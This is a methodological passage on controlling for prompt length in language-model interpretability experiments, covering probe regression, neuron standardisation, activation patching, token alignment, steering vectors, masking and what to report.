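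Another check in the paper probably contains an error. A classifier that used only the number of options reportedly scored 33.3%, which is no better than guessing among the three datasets, yet the researchers take this as confirmation that option count is easy to exploit. A working classifier would score about 67%, because it would recognise all the αNLI items and guess between LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options. A better check compared only LogiQA and ARC, and the probe still separated them almost perfectly. Option count is therefore not necessary for the separation, but the two datasets also differ in vocabulary and subject matter.

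### The steering test

Sahoo and colleagues have two other pieces of evidence that don't depend on the regression. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three task types, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. They consider this only marginally above the 33.3% expected by chance, but with 750 items the difference is about five standard errors, so the written reasoning does seem to vary somewhat with the type of task.

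They also tested whether the direction between two types affects the model's answers. They took items that the model had answered incorrectly and added the direction to its activations at layer 32. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions apparently did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286.

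This test avoids the collinearity problem but is very weak, because it used at most 15 items. If it used all 15, then 40.0% is six correct answers, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 64%, and the random directions averaged 4.75 correct answers. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result could have been significant at the 0.05 level only if the chosen direction had produced more correct answers than every random one. That it didn't is poor evidence that the direction has no effect. The direction also combines reasoning type with dataset, and a model could represent the type of reasoning even if pushing it toward another type didn't correct its mistakes.

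### When to regress and when to collect new data

Before removing any variables, the experimenter should try to predict the label from those variables alone. If the variables predict it perfectly, the score after removal is fixed in advance and only new data can help. The formula for the remaining content effect also works for several variables at once if r² is replaced by the share of the label's variance that they jointly explain, which is 100% for Sahoo and colleagues' three variables.

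If length predicts the label imperfectly, regression is reasonable as long as both labels have plenty of items across a common range of lengths. Items outside that range are better left out. A correlation between length and label of up to about 0.6, or a length-only AUC of up to about 0.85, seems a sensible limit, though this is a matter of judgement. Using the within-label slope preserves the full content effect at higher correlations, but the standard error of the estimated effect grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − r²). It grows by a factor of 1.25 at r = 0.6 and 2.3 at r = 0.9, and offsetting the latter would take about five times as many items. Selecting a matched subset of items isn't always safer, since Snoek and colleagues found that it inflated accuracy by tending to discard the items that were hardest to classify.

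New data must break the link between the label and the variable being controlled for. For reasoning types, at least some datasets have to contain several types in the same format, for example by labelling the kinds of reasoning within LogiQA. Adding more datasets of each type would not be enough for the regression, because the dataset would still determine the type. For length, each label needs both short and long prompts.

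## Repeating the comparison at several lengths and intervening on the model

Padding, matching and regression can make two conditions comparable in length, but each usually gives the content effect at only one length, and the effect may be larger or smaller at others. In the following invented example, a linear probe is applied at the last token of a question, and its score is 0.05 when no text comes before the question. The experimenter then puts either the target text or neutral text before the question, at three lengths.

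| Added tokens | Score, target text | Score, neutral text | Total change | Length effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 1,600 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The total change barely depends on length, but at 1,600 tokens, neutral text alone produces 0.23 of the 0.40. An experimenter who never ran the neutral text would miss this and conclude that a long passage works about as well as a short one. The content effect is 0.40, 0.32 or 0.17 depending on the length, so no single number is the effect "corrected for length". If two studies matched lengths, one at 100 tokens and the other at 1,600, their content effects would differ by more than a factor of two even if both were correct.

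If the scores are probabilities, the content effects also fall in log-odds, from 2.20 to 1.58 and then 0.74, so the probability scale doesn't explain the decline.

Testing three lengths can show that an effect changes with length, but it doesn't establish how large the effect will be at longer lengths. The neutral scores in the table fit the curve 0.04 + 0.006√n exactly, which predicts 0.52 at 6,400 tokens. A curve that rises by another 0.12 when the length next quadruples predicts 0.40, and a straight line through the last two points predicts 0.76. The tested lengths should therefore cover the whole range the conclusion is about. Spacing them by a constant factor makes sense because 100 extra tokens change a 100-token prompt far more than a 1,600-token one.

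The experimenter also has to decide how to lengthen the target text. A court report of 1,600 tokens normally contains more facts than one of 100, so using longer reports is right for questions about longer documents. To test how much of a fixed message's effect remains in a longer text, the experimenter can keep the same 100-token report, add neutral text to bring the total to 400 or 1,600 tokens, and compare the result with neutral text alone at the same total length.

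### A length check on single neurons

The unit of measurement for activations can itself depend on prompt length. Wilam's preprint *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) measured how much this matters in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained on code. The study looks for neurons that respond to parts of the Python language, such as the for loop. The model has 147,456 neurons, which are the individual elements of its feed-forward layers.

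Wilam generated three sets of prompts. The target set contains the construct in its normal role, for example a working for loop. The control set contains the same word in another role, for example inside a comment, a string or a name. The baseline set is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct. In the target and control sets, Wilam recorded each neuron's activation x at the construct's first token and standardised it:

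z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over baseline-set tokens of the same type and in the same fifth of the prompt. The four token types (keywords, identifiers, symbols, and newlines or indents) and five parts of the prompt give 20 combinations. The neuron's response to the construct is the mean of z over the target set minus the mean of z over the control set.

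Dividing prompts into fifths provides baseline data for every combination even though the prompts range from 2 to 313 tokens. However, padding can change the σ used to standardise a response by moving a token into a different fifth. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 2 higher in the target set than in the control set. A loop at token 25 of a 50-token prompt is in the third fifth. With 50 tokens of padding in front, it is at token 75 of 100, in the fourth fifth. If σ is 1 in the third fifth and 2 in the fourth, the standardised response falls from 2 to 1, although the neuron's activations haven't changed.

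Wilam tested for length effects by comparing three levels of padding for 31 constructs. The median share of a construct's neurons flagged as length-sensitive was 2.4%, but the share was above 5% for eight statements. For these eight, the padding came before the construct and moved it into a later fifth in 54% to 98% of prompts. Wilam then repeated the calculation with the unit from the unpadded prompt.

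| Statement | Neurons flagged, unit changes with padding | Neurons flagged, original unit kept |
|---|---|---|
| with | 55% | 40% |
| for | 49% | 31% |
| if | 47% | 31% |
| while | 36% | 19% |
| from … import | 31% | 16% |
| assert | 21% | 14% |
| del | 10% | Below 5% |
| return | 8% | Below 5% |

Keeping the original unit reduced the flagged share by a median of 41% and a separate "length index" by a median of 26%. The preprint doesn't give a formula for this index or the padding levels in tokens, so the 26% is hard to interpret by itself. For the `with` statement, the lowest cosine similarity between results at different padding levels rose from 0.79 to 0.97. Standardisation therefore accounted for part of the apparent length effect, but most of the effect remained without it.

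The remainder could affect the comparison between the target and control sets, because padding is not equally common in them. In the for-loop sets, a third of the target prompts have no padding, compared with 24% of the control prompts. Wilam argues that standardising prevents this imbalance from affecting the result. However, 31% of the loop's neurons are still length-sensitive when the unit is fixed, so the argument may not hold for them. Wilam doesn't correct the sensitive constructs for length, but advises against comparing them across prompts of different lengths.

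A software error made the length effect look larger in an earlier run. The files stored activations in order of prompt length, but the analysis treated them as if they were in the original order, so it paired activations with the wrong prompts. Correcting this lowered the median length index from 1.21 to 0.75 and the median flagged share from 3.9% to 2.4%. Sorting prompts by length is a common way to reduce padding, so this mistake is easy to repeat. Running a few prompts one at a time and comparing their activations with the stored ones would catch it.

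The percentages apply to single neurons in one model, on short prompts with a median length of 55 tokens. Wilam didn't test the residual stream or longer contexts. But anyone who standardises activations by relative position can repeat the calculation with the unit held fixed.

### Copying activations from one run into another

Even at equal length, a difference in activations doesn't show that the model uses it to produce its answer. Activation patching tests this by changing the activations directly. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard version, which takes three runs:

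1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a receiving prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the receiving prompt again, but overwrite chosen activations with the saved ones.

If the answer in the third run moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", the overwritten activations influence the answer. This influence is usually measured as recovery, the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes, as in the earlier test with animal names. Zhang and Nanda recommend calculating recovery from the difference between the two answers' logits, which are their scores before softmax. For example, if the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit is 6 in the source run, −6 in the receiving run and 3 after patching, the patch closes 9 of the 12 points, a recovery of 0.75.

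Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary to maintain it.

They also stress that a patch traces only what differs between the two prompts. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian finds those that handle the language. If the prompts differ in length, the patch also traces length. In the running example, overwriting the state at the question's last token with the state from the question alone removes the total change. Overwriting it with the state from a filler run of equal length removes only the content effect, so claims about the passage's content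 should rely on the equal-length filler run.

The choice of layer also matters because the final token's state in a late layer already contains the results of all earlier processing. Copying that state can therefore reproduce the source answer almost completely without revealing where the model computed it.

### Aligning the two prompts token by token

Patching software usually identifies an activation by its layer and position. If one prompt has an extra token, every later position refers to different words in the two runs. The example shows this for a tokenizer that makes each word one token.

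| Position | Source | Receiving | Result of copying by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The | Correct |
| 2 | Eiffel | Colosseum | Half a name replaces a whole one |
| 3 | Tower | is | A noun replaces a verb |
| 4 | is | in | The final state now belongs to "is" |
| 5 | in | – | No place to copy to |

A tokenizer that split "Colosseum" into two tokens would align the same pair. In the running example, the question takes up positions 1 to 20 when it stands alone and 501 to 520 when it follows the passage. Copying the state at position 20 of the question-only prompt into position 20 of the longer prompt would put the question mark's state onto a word in the middle of the passage.

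The experimenter can instead match tokens by content and copy position 20 into position 520. In a model with rotary positions, this puts the residual stream vector in the right place, though the vector still carries the length effect. The model also rotates each key according to its position. If the experimenter copies a key after this rotation, attention from position 521 will treat it as 501 positions away instead of one. GPT-2's residual stream has the same problem because the model adds absolute position vectors to it.

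Zhang and Nanda avoided these problems through their choice of prompts. Their factual dataset has 145 pairs of prompts, and both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens under GPT-2's tokenizer. For addition and subtraction, they used numbers only up to 250 because larger ones can split into several tokens. For a task about years, they kept only years that the tokenizer splits into two two-digit tokens.

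Giving two passages the same number of tokens is not always enough for patching. In two unrelated passages of 500 tokens, position 250 may be "verdict" in one and "the" in the other. Patching a single position inside the passage then means little, because only the question's tokens correspond. To patch inside the passage, an experimenter can write a second version that differs in only a few tokens, such as the name of the winning party, or replace the whole span at once, as in the transplants of filler positions described earlier.

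If no aligned replacement exists, adding random noise to the vectors of the important input tokens keeps every token in place, but it can disrupt the model in other ways. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers swapped one name for the other, the heads showed the same pattern with the names' roles exchanged. When they added noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer replacing tokens and suggest noise only where alignment isn't possible.

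### Padding in activation addition

Subtracting the activations of two prompts position by position also requires equal lengths. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, do this to change what a model writes. They take a prompt with the desired property and one without it, compute the difference between their activations at some layer, and add it to the activations of a user's prompt:

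new activations = h(user prompt) + c × [h(with) − h(without)]

The number c sets the strength of the intervention. If the two prompts differ in length, the algorithm pads the end of the shorter one, and the researchers report that whitespace works well for this. Because attention is causal, this padding can't change the activations of the real words before it. When the researchers needed a neutral prompt, repeated whitespace worked best and the end-of-text token worked notably badly.

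But padding at the end equalises the number of tokens without aligning them. One of the pairs Turner and colleagues used is "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". If each word is one token, the subtraction pairs them as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With | I | talk | about | weddings | constantly | (space) | (space) |
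| Without | I | do | not | talk | about | weddings | constantly |

Only the first word lines up. At position 4, the difference is "weddings" minus "talk", and at position 6 it is whitespace minus "weddings". The vector still made GPT-2-XL write about weddings in the paper's example, so steering can work even when the words don't line up. Interpreting the vector as the meaning of the negation would require a closer pair, such as one using "I really do talk about weddings constantly", which has the same number of words and lines up from position 4 onward.

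### Missed effects and false ones

A patch can leave the output unchanged for several reasons. *PatchLens* (2026) gives only one, that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. Overwriting one of two components in a working run also changes nothing if the other can do the job alone, and restoring one of them in a failing run changes nothing if the job needs both. Heimersheim and Nanda show that copying in the opposite direction reveals both components in each case. They also describe backup components, which partly take over when another part of the model fails. In one experiment they cite, backups compensated for about 70% of the original component's contribution, leaving only 30% visible.

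Patching can also appear to restore an answer when it has only damaged the model. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 2 and "Rome" a logit of 8 in the receiving run, and the difference ("Paris" minus "Rome") is 6 in the source run. A misplaced vector disrupts the model so that "Rome" falls to 2 while "Paris" stays at 2. The difference rises from −6 to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5 although the patch added nothing in favour of "Paris". Misaligned tokens are a likely source of such damage, so an error in length matching can appear as a positive result. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit separately to detect this. Another control is to copy activations from an unrelated prompt into the same place.

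The size of the change in the output is not enough evidence by itself. Turner and colleagues found that random vectors changed GPT-2-XL's next-token probabilities more than the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector of the same size did.

A patching result also applies only to the kind of prompts used. A component that carries the passage's content at 100 tokens may matter less at 1,600, so a claim about several lengths requires patching between equally long prompts at each length.

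### Hiding text from attention

Masking blocks attention to a passage instead of replacing activations, so it needs no second prompt and no alignment between prompts. Comparing activations shows only that the passage changed a state, while masking can show whether a particular token has to attend to the passage directly for that change to occur.

Information can still travel indirectly through other tokens, which the masking test on Llama 3.3 70B did not rule out. Masking also removes tokens that compete for attention. In the invented attention head from the beginning, hiding 980 of the 999 competing tokens raises the relevant token's weight from 0.13 to 0.89, regardless of the hidden tokens' content.

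Hiding filler of equal length in another run controls for this. Suppose hiding a 500-token passage from the final token raises accuracy by 8 points, and hiding filler in the same place raises it by 5. The 3-point difference is the effect of the passage's content relative to that filler. But if the mask hides the text from every later token, the model can use neither text, so the two masked runs are identical. The calculation then reduces to the accuracy with visible filler minus the accuracy with the visible passage, which requires no masking. A mask adds information mainly when it blocks only part of the model's access to the text, for example at certain layers or for certain tokens.

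### Uncertainty over items and fillers

Repeating an experiment gives a fair estimate of uncertainty only if the repetitions vary everything the conclusion should cover. Wilam generated every set of prompts twice, changing the names and surroundings but keeping the same eight basic forms of each construct. The disagreement between the two versions understated the uncertainty because it left out the variation between forms, so Wilam calculated intervals by resampling the forms.

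The corresponding sources of variation in a length experiment are the questions and the fillers. If every question appears with every filler, the standard error of the content effect is roughly

√(s_Q²/Q + s_F²/F),

where Q and F are the numbers of questions and fillers, s_Q is the standard deviation of the effect across questions, and s_F is its standard deviation across fillers. With invented values of 0.20 for s_Q and 0.06 for s_F, 50 questions and one filler give a standard error of 0.066. Using 500 questions lowers it only to 0.061, while using four fillers with the original 50 questions lowers it to 0.041. An experimenter with one filler can't estimate s_F and would report 0.028, less than half the real figure.

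### What to report

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes auditing steps for patching experiments, which include measuring both unpatched runs first, reproducing a subset of the patches, and testing other metrics, prompts and random seeds. A report on a comparison between texts of different length should contain similar details:

- the token count in each condition, from the model's own tokenizer and with the template included, and the largest difference within any pair;
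- the filler text or the code that generates it, where it stands in the prompt, and which tokens can attend to it;
- the layer and token at which the experimenter reads the model, and how many tokens come before that point;
- the averaging rule, the tokens it includes, and whether the experimenter chose it before seeing the results;
- the source of the mean and standard deviation used for any standardisation, and whether they change with prompt length;
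- the score with nothing added and the scores with target text and with filler at every length, not only the differences between them;
- the number of items and fillers, the uncertainty over both, and the separate result for each filler;
- for patching, the two prompts, how their tokens align, the direction of copying, the scores of both answers in all three runs, and the result of an unrelated patch;
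- for masking, which tokens the mask hides from which others, at which layers, and the result of hiding equally long filler.
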